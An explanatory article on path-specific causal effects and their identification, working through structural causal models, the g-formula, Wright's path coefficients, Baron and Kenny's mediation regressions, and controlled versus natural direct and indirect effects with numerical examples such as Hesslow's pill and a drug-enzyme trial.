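# Path-specific causal effects and when they can be identified

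## What do causal graphs and counterfactuals say, and what does it mean to identify an effect?

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen routes. The idea comes from causal inference, the study of what happens to one quantity when somebody changes another. The standard example is a birth-control pill, which Hesslow described in a 1976 note on probability and causation and Pearl (2001) discussed again in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. The pill may cause thrombosis, the formation of clots in blood vessels. But it also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which raises that risk.

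The two influences can cancel each other out, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 1 woman in 1,000 gets thrombosis if she neither takes the pill nor becomes pregnant. The pill adds 3 cases per 1,000 and pregnancy adds 10. The pill also lowers the share of women who become pregnant from 40% to 10%. The risk is then 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 per 1,000 without the pill and 1 + 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 per 1,000 with it, so even a perfectly run trial would find no difference.

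That overall effect of zero is correct for the trial's population but a poor guide for anyone outside it. Among women who would not become pregnant with or without the pill, the pill raises the risk from 1 to 4 per 1,000. Pearl wants to isolate the chemical effect because it reflects a stable biological relationship, whereas the overall effect changes with marital status and anything else that affects pregnancy.

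Philosophers disagreed for years about whether the birth control pill affects thrombosis in two ways or merely affects different women differently. According to Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, Ellery Eells denied that the pill is causally relevant to thrombosis in two ways within any one population, while Nancy Cartwright tried to separate the two ways by asking which women had avoided pregnancy because of the pill. Weinberger argues that both looked for the answer in probabilities within groups of people, when it lies in the equations that connect the variables.

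### Graphs, functions and noise

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may affect another directly, meaning not through other variables in the graph. If A is taking the pill, M is pregnancy and Y is thrombosis, the graph is A → M → Y together with A → Y. The arrow A → Y stands for the chemical route, and it would become a chain of arrows if someone measured the blood chemical and added it to the graph.

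A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so A is the parent of M, and A and M are the parents of Y. A directed path follows arrows forward, and there are two from A to Y, A → Y and A → M → Y. No directed path may return to its starting point. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for one.

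A structural causal model adds a function and a noise term for every variable:

$$A=f_A(U_A),\qquad M=f_M(A,U_M),\qquad Y=f_Y(A,M,U_Y).$$

The noise terms U stand for everything outside the graph that makes one woman differ from another. Once their values are fixed, the functions settle all the rest, so a setting of the noise can serve as a description of one person (a "unit", in the literature's word). The pill numbers above come out of the following functions, if U_M and U_Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

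- M = 1 if U_M < 0.4 − 0.3A, and 0 otherwise.
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.001 + 0.003A + 0.010M, and 0 otherwise.

An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the function for A with the constant a and leaves every other function alone. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the potential outcome from this altered model: Y(a) is the value that Y takes for a given unit after the replacement. With a for the active value (taking the pill) and a* for the reference value (not taking it), the total effect is

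$$TE = E[Y(a)] - E[Y(a^*)].$$

Three imaginary women show what the average conceals.

| Woman | U_M | U_Y | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.7 | 0.002 | not pregnant, no thrombosis | not pregnant, thrombosis |
| Ida | 0.2 | 0.006 | pregnant, thrombosis | not pregnant, no thrombosis |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.003 | pregnant, thrombosis | not pregnant, thrombosis |

The pill harms Nora and protects Ida, and Eells could reply that they are two kinds of women. Ruth's case is harder to explain this way, because the pill removes one cause of her thrombosis and supplies another, yet its total effect on her is zero. If we accept that the functions describe a single person, both routes operate in her, and her zero total effect does not come from averaging over people.

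Two assumptions connect causal graphs and counterfactuals to observable data, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) set out both in *Causal Inference*. Consistency requires that a person who has A = a shows the outcome Y(a), which presumes that "taking the pill" means one well-defined thing. Autonomy requires that intervening on A leaves the other functions unchanged. It can fail because giving people a treatment may change how they behave or how they report the outcome. Their framework also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's outcomes, which is doubtful for vaccines, for instance. Even when all these assumptions hold, nobody ever observes both Y(a) and Y(a*) for the same woman, which is why the averages matter so much.

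### When data fix an effect

Comparing treated with untreated people can mislead because of confounding: E[Y | A = a] differs from E[Y(a)], typically because something influences both A and Y. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the observed difference in survival and the total effect have opposite signs. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients show hypertension, nobody else does, and physicians usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with hypertension. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Taking the drug is therefore associated with survival 42 percentage points higher, although its total effect is to lower survival by 15 points.

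A quantity is identified, from a stated kind of data and under stated assumptions, if every model that meets the assumptions and generates those data gives the quantity the same value. Identification concerns what could be learned from an unlimited supply of the data, so a larger sample of the same data cannot make an unidentified quantity identified. To show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two models that meet the assumptions and generate the same data but give the quantity different values.

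Bareinboim and colleagues give such a pair, using two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, with values 0 and 1. In the separate-coins model, A copies U₁ and Y copies U₂. In the shared-coins model, A is 1 exactly when the coins match, and Y copies U₁, except that Y is also 1 when A = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. That exception never arises while A follows its own rule, since A = 1 requires matching coins. Both models therefore produce each of the four combinations of A and Y a quarter of the time, so an observer would conclude that A and Y are unrelated. Forcing A to be 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at 1/2 in the separate-coins model but raises it to 3/4 in the shared-coins model, because the exception can now occur. An observer could not work out which probability to expect from records of A and Y alone, however many there were.

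In the shared-coins model, the same coins affect both A and Y, so they are a hidden common cause. Suppose background knowledge rules out any such cause, so that the noise terms are independent, and the graph is A → Y. This excludes the shared-coins model, and every remaining model gives 1/2. We get a single answer only because we assumed there was no hidden common cause, which the data could not have confirmed.

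For any graph without hidden common causes, a single rule turns observational data into the result of an intervention. James Robins published it in 1986 as the g-formula, and Wang and colleagues note that others later rediscovered it under different names. The observational distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. To obtain the distribution under do(A = a), delete the factor for A and put a wherever A appears in the factors that are left:

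$$P(v\mid do(A=a))=\prod_{V_i\neq A}P(v_i\mid \text{parents of }V_i)\Big|_{A=a}.$$

Here v denotes the values of all variables other than A. Every factor on the right is a conditional frequency, so we can compute the right side without an experiment, as long as each treatment occurs among every kind of person the formula averages over.

The pill shows the rule at work once a confounder enters. Let C be a family history of clotting, which half the women have and which adds 4 cases per 1,000. Physicians prescribe the pill to 80% of women without such a history and to only 20% of women with one. For simplicity C has no bearing on pregnancy, so the new arrows are C → A and C → Y. In the raw records the pill now looks protective, with 5.8 cases per 1,000 among women who take it and 8.2 among those who do not, because the women most prone to clots have largely been steered away from it. The g-formula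 gives

$$P(Y(a)=1)=\sum_{c}\sum_{m}P(c)\,P(m\mid a)\,P(Y=1\mid a,m,c).$$

In cases per 1,000, the four terms with the pill (no history and not pregnant, no history and pregnant, then the same two with a history) are

0.5 × 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 14 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 18 = 7.0,

and without the pill they are

0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 15 = 7.0.

The total effect is again zero, as it should be, because family history changed who takes the pill but not how the pill works. We get this answer from the records by weighting each family-history group by its share of the whole population, P(c), instead of its share among pill-takers.

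To estimate the total effect, an analyst must adjust for family history but not for pregnancy (M). Comparing women with the same history and the same pregnancy status would give a difference of 3 per 1,000 in every group. That figure is informative, but it is not the total effect, because holding M fixed blocks one of the routes by which A acts.

### What experiments add and what they leave open

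Observational data give the joint distribution of the variables as they occur. An experiment on A assigns the pill at random and gives the distribution of M and Y under do(A = a). Because assignment is random, the experiment gives the total effect without any assumption about common causes. Experimenters could in principle also set M, alone or jointly with A, and setting both would give P(Y = y | do(A = a, M = m)). The results of all possible experiments on the graph's variables are the most that intervention can provide. In a graph without hidden common causes, the g-formula computes all these results from observational data, so the three kinds of data are equally informative. With hidden common causes, they can differ in which effects they identify.

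Experiments cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Wang and colleagues take an example from a textbook by Peters and co-authors, in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Heads and tails are equally likely to win, so the total effect of the call is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you the money. In a rigged version of the game, the host ignores your call and pays out based on a second coin, so a different call would have changed nothing. Experiments on the call cannot distinguish the two games, because either call has a 50% chance of winning in both.

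The two games differ in how one player's outcomes under different calls are related. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines counterfactual questions as questions about the joint distribution of what happened and what would have happened under each forced value, all computed from the same noise. A nested counterfactual such as Y(a, M(a*)) also combines two treatments in one person, because it sets A to a while M takes the value it would have under a*.

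Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this gap exists for almost every structural causal model. Observational data leave some experimental results undetermined, and experimental data leave some counterfactuals undetermined. The exceptions, which have measure zero, include a model in which Y simply copies A, where experiments determine everything. The theorem concerns data taken alone, and the researchers warn against concluding from it that causal inference is impossible. A graph, or some other assumption about the mechanism, can close the gap for a particular quantity, as the g-formula did for the total effect.

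In Hesslow's case, a patient might well ask how often the pill causes thrombosis in a woman who would otherwise have escaped it, and this question falls in the gap. Under the original functions, without family history, the pill harms 2.1 women per 1,000 in this way and protects another 2.1. Suppose each woman instead has four independent noise terms for thrombosis in place of the single U_Y, one for each combination of pill and pregnancy, with the same four risks. Every experiment on A, M or both gives the same results as before, and there is still no hidden common cause, but the pill now harms almost 5.0 women per 1,000.

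## Why do path coefficients mislead outside linear models?

The pill's two routes were easy to separate because the invented risks form a linear model. Multiplying the coefficients along the route through pregnancy gives −0.3 × 10 = −3 cases per 1,000. Adding the direct effect of 3, which is the same whether or not a woman is pregnant, gives a total of zero. This method is about a century old, and it fails when the treatment changes the mediator's effect on the outcome. It also fails when the mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause, which can happen even in a linear model.

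### Multiplying along paths and adding over them

The geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918, but other scientists showed little interest at first, according to *Wright's path analysis* (2024). A path coefficient is a number attached to an arrow from one variable to another. It gives the change in the second variable when the first rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed. *The Method of Path Coefficients* (Wright, 1934) presented the method as a way to relate the correlations among variables to the functional relations among them.

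His rule, which Pearl restates in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, is simplest for variables rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. To find the correlation between two variables, list the paths that connect them, multiply the coefficients along each path and add up the products. These paths may run against arrows as well as along them, but a path with two arrowheads meeting at one variable doesn't count. Let k be the coefficient on A → M, b the one on M → Y and c′ the one on A → Y. If there are no hidden common causes, then

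$$r_{AM}=k,\qquad r_{AY}=c'+kb,\qquad r_{MY}=b+kc'.$$

If the three correlations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, solving the equations gives k = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c′ = 0.2. The correlation of 0.5 between A and Y splits into 0.2 along the direct arrow and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through M. The correlation between M and Y includes 0.1 from the path M ← A → Y, which is not an effect of M on Y.

Only directed paths count toward the effect of an intervention on A. In a linear model, the effect of raising A by one unit along any one path is the product of that path's coefficients, and the total effect is the sum of these products.

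The arrows are assumptions. If M causes A instead, with the same 0.5 on the reversed arrow, all three correlations stay the same. The 0.3 then comes from confounding, and A has no effect through M. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses such a reversal to criticize definitions of the indirect effect based on regression slopes, because the slope of M on A is nonzero in both cases.

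### Baron and Kenny's regressions

In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny turned this arithmetic into a procedure. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as one of the most cited methods in social science. The analyst regresses M on A, Y on A, and Y on both A and M. Baron and Kenny conclude that M is a mediator if A affects M, A affects Y in the regression without M, and M affects Y in the regression with both. Newsom's *Testing Mediation with Regression Analysis* (2025) still presents a four-step version for psychology students.

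There are two ways to get the size of the indirect effect from these regressions. The product method multiplies k by b. The difference method takes the coefficient of A in the regression without M, call it c, and subtracts the coefficient c′ from the regression with M. To see why they agree, substitute the equation for M into the equation for Y:

$$Y=c'A+b(m_0+kA+U_M)+U_Y=bm_0+(c'+kb)A+(bU_M+U_Y).$$

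So c = c′ + kb, and c − c′ = kb.

*Linear Model and Extensions* notes that the two estimates are also exactly equal in every data set if the analyst fits all three regressions by ordinary least squares with the same covariates. This equality follows from algebra and holds even when the causal model is false, so it is not evidence that either method has measured an effect.

Hesslow's pill would fail Baron and Kenny's test, which requires A to affect Y in the regression without M. The proportion mediated, a common summary that divides the indirect effect by the total effect, doesn't help here either. *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026) simulates cases in which the two routes have opposite signs. In one case, the indirect effect is −0.20 and the total effect is 0.20, so the "proportion" is −1. When the routes nearly cancelled, estimates of the proportion ranged over several orders of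 magnitude and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### When the treatment changes what the mediator does

Now let the effect of M depend on A:

$$M=m_0+kA+U_M,\qquad Y=c'A+bM+dAM+U_Y,$$

where the noise terms have mean zero. Hold M at a value m and raise A from 0 to 1. The outcome changes by c′ + dm, so the effect of A with M held fixed depends on where somebody holds it. The total effect is

$$TE=c'+(b+d)(m_0+k)-bm_0=c'+kb+dm_0+dk.$$

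*Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models* (Kim, 2026) gives the same total for a version with covariates. The formula still contains the product kb, but c′ and kb no longer add up to the total.

A hypothetical trial from Pearl shows how large the gap can be. Students are randomly assigned to enter a training program or not (A), some do more than three hours of homework a week (M), and some pass an exam (Y). The table gives the pass rates.

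| | Less homework | More homework |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 20% | 30% |
| Program | 40% | 80% |

The program raises the share of students who do more homework from 40% to 75%. In the notation above, c′ = 0.20, b = 0.10, d = 0.30, m₀ = 0.40 and k = 0.35. The total effect is

0.20 + 0.035 + 0.12 + 0.105 = 0.46.

The program raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points when homework is held low and by 50 when it is held high. Subtracting these effects from the total leaves 26 points and −4 points, respectively, for the part that supposedly runs through homework, while the product is 3.5 points. The coefficient c′ doesn't identify a single direct effect either, because its value depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Coding less homework as 1 and more homework as 0 gives c′ = 0.50 instead of 0.20 in the same data.

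The trouble comes mostly from the term dk, which is 0.105 here. It exists only because the program both increases homework and makes homework more useful, and the equations don't determine which route it should be assigned to. Any general definition of direct and indirect effects, including Pearl's counterfactual definition of natural effects, has to specify this.

If the analyst leaves out the interaction and applies Baron and Kenny's procedure, the regression averages the 20-point and 50-point effects, with weights that depend on how many students fall into each combination of program and homework. The estimate therefore changes with the share of students the trial assigns to the program.

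| Share assigned to the program | "Direct" coefficient | Product, or difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Every row adds up to 0.46, and the product and difference methods agree in each one. But the indirect effect triples from the top row to the bottom, even though the program and the students are the same.

Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, trace the difficulty to certain types of individual. One type corresponds, in the exam example, to a student who does extra homework only if she is in the program, and who passes only with both the program and the extra homework. If a teacher holds her homework low, she fails with or without the program, so its effect looks indirect. If the teacher holds it high, she passes only if she is in the program, so the effect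 looks direct. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that comparing adjusted with unadjusted effects is reliable only if nobody in the population is of this type.

Their condition is stricter than d = 0, which concerns only averages. Suppose half the students need both the program and more homework to pass, while the other half need only one of them. The pass rate is 0 with neither, 1/2 with only one and 1 with both, so d = 0 even though the program and homework interact in every student. We cannot establish the stricter condition from data because no one observes the same student under all four combinations.

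*Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (Lok and Bosch, 2019) defends the product even with an interaction. Its "organic" indirect effect, taken relative to no treatment, is the effect of shifting untreated people's mediator as the treatment would, but by some other means. In the linear model with interaction this is exactly kb, or 3.5 points for the students. This seems worth knowing, for instance if a school is considering a cheaper way to encourage homework. But the remaining 42.5 points then count as direct, including the 10.5 that depend on the increase in homework.

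### When the mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause

Suppose now that a randomized program adds one hour of homework and does nothing else, and that homework has no effect on scores. Motivation, U, raises both. In suitable units,

$$M=A+U,\qquad Y=U,$$

with A independent of U. A has no effect on Y by any route, and a regression of Y on A alone correctly gives A a coefficient of 0. But U = M − A, and so Y = M − A in every record. A regression of Y on A and M therefore fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 for M and −1 for A.

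The −1 comes from comparing students who do the same amount of homework. Among students who do five hours, those in the program would have done four without it, while those outside it do five on their own. The program students in this group are therefore less motivated, and they score one point lower. Randomization balanced motivation between the two arms, but selecting students with equal homework removed that balance.

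The product method gives an indirect effect of 1 × 1 = 1 and the difference method gives 0 − (−1) = 1, but there is no indirect effect.

The mistake does not show up in the records. In a different school, every hour of homework might really add a point and the program might directly lower the score by a point, so that Y = M − A is the causal mechanism. Both schools would produce the same data, even in a trial that randomizes the program. Because homework affects scores differently in the two schools, its effect cannot be identified from that data. An experimenter could tell the schools apart by also setting the hours of homework, which would change scores in only one of them.

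In general, if A is randomized and the model is linear, the coefficient of A in the regression with M is

$$c'-k\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U_M,U_Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(U_M)}.$$

Pearl derives this for standardized variables. The bias grows with k, so the direct coefficient is most distorted for treatments that strongly affect the mediator, which are the ones people most want to study. He blames the habit of reading "holding M constant" as comparing people with equal M, when it should mean setting M by intervention.

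Charles Judd and Kenny wrote in 1981 that analysts must control for common causes of the mediator and the outcome, but Baron and Kenny's 1986 article didn't mention this. Pearl says that most researchers in the social and psychological sciences then ignored the problem.

### What makes the coefficients causal again

The single-door criterion, which Pearl states for linear models, is a graphical test for whether regression can recover the path coefficient of a single arrow. The arrow A → Y passes if, after it is deleted from the graph, some set of measured variables, none of them downstream of Y, blocks every remaining path between A and Y. The coefficient of A in a regression of Y on A and that set then equals the path coefficient. If A also affects Y through M, and a hidden variable U causes both M and Y, no set of measured variables works. Leaving M out keeps A → M → Y open, while including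 it blocks that path but opens A → M ← U → Y, because two arrowheads meet at M.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) proves that Baron and Kenny's interpretation is valid in their linear model under an assumption called sequential ignorability. This roughly requires that no unmeasured variable confounds A with M or Y, and that none confounds M with Y among people with the same treatment and baseline covariates. Randomizing A guarantees only the first condition. The equations must also be correct. If there is an interaction, the analyst must include it and use formulas that allow for it.

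Linearity can also make it possible to identify effects that a single regression cannot. In the graph A → M₁ → M₂ → Y with a direct arrow A → Y and a hidden common cause of M₁ and Y, no regression of Y on A and the mediators gives the direct coefficient. But separate regressions give the total effect and each of the three coefficients on the long path, so Pearl subtracts their product from the total to obtain the direct effect. Linearity also helps when the treatment affects L, a measured common cause of M and Y. If the coefficients on all the arrows are known, they determine the effect of every path, whereas natural effects are much harder to identify in this graph without a functional form. However, as Pearl says, this approach carries a greater danger that the assumed equations are wrong.

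### Linear mediation models in current work

Statisticians continue to develop linear mediation models, mostly to get more precise estimates or to handle more mediators. Kim keeps the linear equations, includes the interaction, and estimates the shape of the noise from the data instead of assuming it is normal. In simulations, this reduced error in several settings with non-normal noise and made a weak indirect effect much easier to detect when the noise was asymmetric. The method improves precision but doesn't solve hidden confounding, so Kim also recomputes the effects under a range of assumed correlations between the noise in M and the noise in Y. Kim illustrates the method on JOBS II, a randomized trial of a behavioral intervention. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) presents a related sensitivity analysis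 for the original regressions, which covers both the product and difference methods because they are equivalent.

*Difference-in-differences with a mediator* (2026) reports simulations in which a wrong linear model considerably biased the regression-based estimates of direct and indirect effects. The paper proposes an alternative that combines several working models. Its bias stayed small when one of those models was wrong, though its standard errors grew.

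The linearity assumption is harder to drop when there are hundreds or thousands of mediators. Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models*, consider studies of DNA methylation or brain activity, where there may be as many candidate mediators as subjects and each may contribute very little. They estimate the sum of the products of path coefficients over all mediators without assuming that most of these products are zero, and they also estimate each mediator's product separately.

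Lahiry and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific effects are generally not identifiable without assumptions about how the mediators affect one another, but they call the single product a natural target within the linear model. This product is easy to misread because the coefficient of A in the equation for one mediator includes any influence A has on it through other mediators. If methylation at one site affects methylation at a second, the product for the second site combines every path that goes directly from that site to the outcome, including paths that pass through the first site earlier.

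## How do controlled and natural direct effects differ?

Path coefficients left 10.5 of the exam program's 46 percentage points unassigned to either route. Potential outcomes can assign them because they let us define direct and indirect effects without a particular equation for M or Y. These effects have more than one definition, though, because "the mediator stays the same" can mean two things.

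### Holding the mediator still

The controlled direct effect fixes M at one stated value, m, for everyone:

$$CDE(m)=E[Y(a,m)]-E[Y(a^*,m)].$$

There is a separate controlled effect for every m. The natural direct effect instead gives each person the value that M would have had for her under the reference treatment:

$$NDE=E[Y(a,M(a^*))]-E[Y(a^*)].$$

The last term equals E[Y(a*, M(a*))], since giving a person the mediator value she would have had anyway changes nothing. In a linear model without interaction, both effects equal the coefficient on A → Y. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), this is why earlier researchers working with linear equations never had to distinguish them.

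Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a single patient. A drug causes headaches as a side effect, and people with headaches tend to take aspirin. This patient takes aspirin if and only if she takes the drug, and she recovers if and only if she takes both. Let a stand for treatment, a* for no treatment, M = 1 for taking aspirin and Y = 1 for recovery. Then Y(a, 1) = 1, while Y(a, 0), Y(a*, 1) and Y(a*, 0) are all 0.

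With aspirin fixed at 1, her controlled direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1. Her natural direct effect uses the aspirin she takes when untreated, which is none, so it is Y(a, 0) − Y(a*) = 0 − 0 = 0. Both answers are correct. If a nurse is going to give her aspirin in any case, the drug determines whether she recovers. If the manufacturer eliminates the headaches, she will stop taking aspirin and the drug will have no effect on her recovery.

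Another patient responds to the drug in the same way but takes aspirin every day for a bad knee. Her controlled effects are identical, but her natural direct effect is 1. The natural effect depends on what a patient would do untreated, so we must know this to compute it for her, but we don't need to know it to compute her controlled effects.

### Indirect effects and their names

The indirect effect has no controlled version. We can isolate the direct route by holding M constant, but isolating the indirect route would require removing A's direct influence on Y while still letting A change M. Holding a variable constant can't do this, because fixing M blocks the indirect route and fixing A blocks both routes.

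Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not give an indirect effect either. Suppose 40% of students did more homework with or without the exam program, and the pass rates at each homework level, with and without the program, stayed the same. The total effect would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32. Subtracting the controlled direct effect at low homework, 0.20, leaves 0.12, even though the program has no effect through homework.

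The difference is still useful in practice because it is the part of the program's effect that would disappear if a teacher kept everyone's homework low. Robins and Greenland (1992) similarly show, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, that a trial can estimate the fraction of exposure-induced disease that controlling an intermediate variable would prevent, even when the trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects.

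Pearl had himself treated the indirect effect as lacking operational meaning in a book published in 2000. A year later he obtained a definition by turning the natural direct effect around, so that A stays at its reference value while M takes the value it would have had under a:

$$NIE=E[Y(a^*,M(a))]-E[Y(a^*)].$$

For the aspirin patient, this means withholding the drug but giving her the aspirin she would have taken with it. She stays ill, so her natural indirect effect is zero, like her natural direct effect. Yet the drug cures her, so her total effect is 1. Each natural effect is defined by changing only the drug or only the aspirin, with the other kept at its reference value, but she needs both to recover.

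To get parts that add up to the total, we have to make one change on top of the other. Suppose A switches to a for the direct route first, and M responds afterwards:

$$TE=\big\{E[Y(a,M(a^*))]-E[Y(a^*)]\big\}+\big\{E[Y(a)]-E[Y(a,M(a^*))]\big\}.$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation holds in every model. Robins and Greenland named the left-hand bracket the pure direct effect and the right-hand bracket the total indirect effect. If M changes before the direct path is activated, the total effect splits into a pure indirect effect and a total direct effect. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) also sets out this decomposition.

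| "Pure" and "total" names | Definition | In Pearl's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | E[Y(a, M(a*))] − E[Y(a*)] | natural direct effect |
| Total indirect | E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a*))] | minus the natural indirect effect of going from a to a* |
| Pure indirect | E[Y(a*, M(a))] − E[Y(a*)] | natural indirect effect |
| Total direct | E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a*, M(a))] | minus the natural direct effect of going from a to a* |

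A "total" direct or indirect effect includes any part of the effect that occurs only when both the treatment and the mediator change, while a "pure" one excludes it. For the aspirin patient, the pure direct effect of 0 and the total indirect effect of 1 add up to the overall effect of 1, which is her cure.

Later papers do not always use "natural" as Pearl defined it. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) uses "natural indirect effect" for the total version and describes this as common in the mediation literature. *Definition, Identification, and Estimation of the Direct and Indirect Number Needed to* (2025), which converts effects into numbers of patients, uses the same term for the pure version.

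Pearl objects to defining the indirect effect as what remains after subtracting the natural direct effect. He considers the result redundant and says it does not describe the same change, from a* to a, as the other effects. The objection seems too strong. This remainder, the total indirect effect, can also be read as the effect of moving M forward, from M(a*) to M(a), in people who already receive a. This quantity is meaningful but different from the effect of the same change in untreated people.

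### The effects in numbers

Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, uses the exam trial's numbers in an example about a drug (A), a blood enzyme (M) that the drug stimulates, and recovery (Y).

| | Recovery without the enzyme | Recovery with the enzyme | Share of patients with the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Drug | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The controlled direct effects are 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 without the enzyme and 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 with it. The natural effects require four averages, each combining one row of recovery rates with one share. Combining values from different rows is valid because the example assumes independent noise terms.

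$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a^*)]&=0.60\times0.20+0.40\times0.30=0.24\\
E[Y(a,M(a^*))]&=0.60\times0.40+0.40\times0.80=0.56\\
E[Y(a^*,M(a))]&=0.25\times0.20+0.75\times0.30=0.275\\
E[Y(a)]&=0.25\times0.40+0.75\times0.80=0.70
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. (Pearl's printed working has 0.20 × 0.10 where it needs 0.20 × 0.60, but his result is right.) The other effects are also differences between these averages:

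- Natural, or pure, direct effect: 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32
- Total indirect effect: 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14
- Pure indirect effect: 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035
- Total direct effect: 0.70 − 0.275 = 0.425

Both additive splits sum to the total effect of 0.46, one as 0.32 + 0.14 and the other as 0.425 + 0.035. The two pure effects sum to only 0.32 + 0.035 = 0.355. The missing 0.105 is the term dk from the linear model with interaction. The total indirect effect includes it in one split, and the total direct effect includes it in the other. Adding the total direct and total indirect effects counts it twice and gives 0.565.

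The natural direct effect is also an average of the controlled effects, weighted by the share of untreated patients at each enzyme level: 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.32. Unlike the coefficient c′, the natural effect does not depend on how an analyst codes the mediator.

Pearl distinguishes the part of the drug's benefit for which mediation by the enzyme is necessary, 0.14/0.46 or about 30%, from the part for which it would be sufficient, 0.035/0.46 or a little under 8%. He concludes that the enzyme acts more as a catalyst for the drug than as a cure. The 30% is a share of the 46-point gain, not of "those recovered", as Pearl loosely puts it, because 24% of patients recover without the drug. It also doesn't count individuals, since some patients might do worse with more enzyme while a larger number do better.

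The total indirect effect here is about four times the pure indirect effect. The number of patients needed for one additional recovery (the reciprocal of the effect) is about 7 for the total version and 29 for the pure version. Papers may call either one the "natural indirect effect", so readers need the formula to know which is meant.

### Which decision needs which effect

Each effect compares two things that somebody could in principle do. The table uses the drug's numbers.

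| Decision | Recovery | Relevant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the existing drug | 24% → 70% | total, 0.46 |
| Introduce it where a rule keeps the enzyme out of everyone's blood | 20% → 40% | controlled, 0.20 |
| Introduce it where a rule supplies the enzyme to everyone | 30% → 80% | controlled, 0.50 |
| Introduce a version that does not stimulate the enzyme | 24% → 56% | natural direct, 0.32 |
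| Replace the existing drug with that version | 70% → 56% | total indirect, a loss of 0.14 |
| Introduce something that only raises the enzyme, as the drug would | 24% → 27.5% | pure indirect, 0.035 |
| Replace the existing drug with that stimulant | 70% → 27.5% | total direct, a loss of 0.425 |

Recovery among treated patients is 40% if the enzyme is suppressed in everyone, but 56% if the drug is redesigned so that it no longer stimulates the enzyme. The rates differ because 40% of patients have the enzyme without any help from the drug, and the redesign lets them keep it. Pearl makes the same point about the headaches. A manufacturer that removes the side effect disables only the arrow from the drug to the headache, so patients still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them.

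*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) applies a rival definition of the direct effect to the redesigned drug. In its account, the new drug is cheaper and matches the existing one except that it has no effect on the enzyme, and Pearl concludes that it would reduce the probability of recovery by 30%. More exactly, it would reduce the drug's benefit by 30%, while the probability of recovery would fall from 70% to 56%, or by a fifth. The paper's measure of the direct effect lies between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on what share of the population currently takes the existing drug. That range matches an average of the two controlled effects over the enzyme levels in the whole current population, treated and untreated. This seems the wrong average for the manufacturer's question. The new drug would not raise anyone's enzyme level, however many people take the old one today, so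 the natural direct effect of 0.32 is the better forecast.

Hiring discrimination raises the same issues. Let a* stand for a man, a for a woman, M for qualifications and Y for being hired. Pearl quotes a 1996 American court ruling, *Carson versus Bethlehem Steel*, which asks whether the employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or other such group "and everything else had been the same". He considers the natural direct effect a literal translation of this test. Here, that effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as they treat women's, while each man kept his own qualifications. This comparison makes sense without changing an applicant's gender, because the employer's perception of gender is what affects hiring.

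A controlled direct effect would correspond to an experiment in which every application form shows the same schooling. This effect could miss a pattern that Pearl describes as not uncommon, in which employers prefer men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. If job level is the mediator, fixing it at one value shows only half of the pattern, and averaging over all values can hide it.

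Suppose a law forbids employers to ask about gender and they have no other way of telling. Pearl attributes any remaining gap in hiring to the indirect effect of gender through qualifications. The size of that gap depends on how employers treat applicants whose gender they do not know, which the law does not determine. If they treat everyone as they now treat men, the gap is the pure indirect effect, which is the case Pearl has in mind. If they treat everyone as they now treat women, it is the total indirect effect. With an interaction as strong as the enzyme's, one gap would be four times the other.

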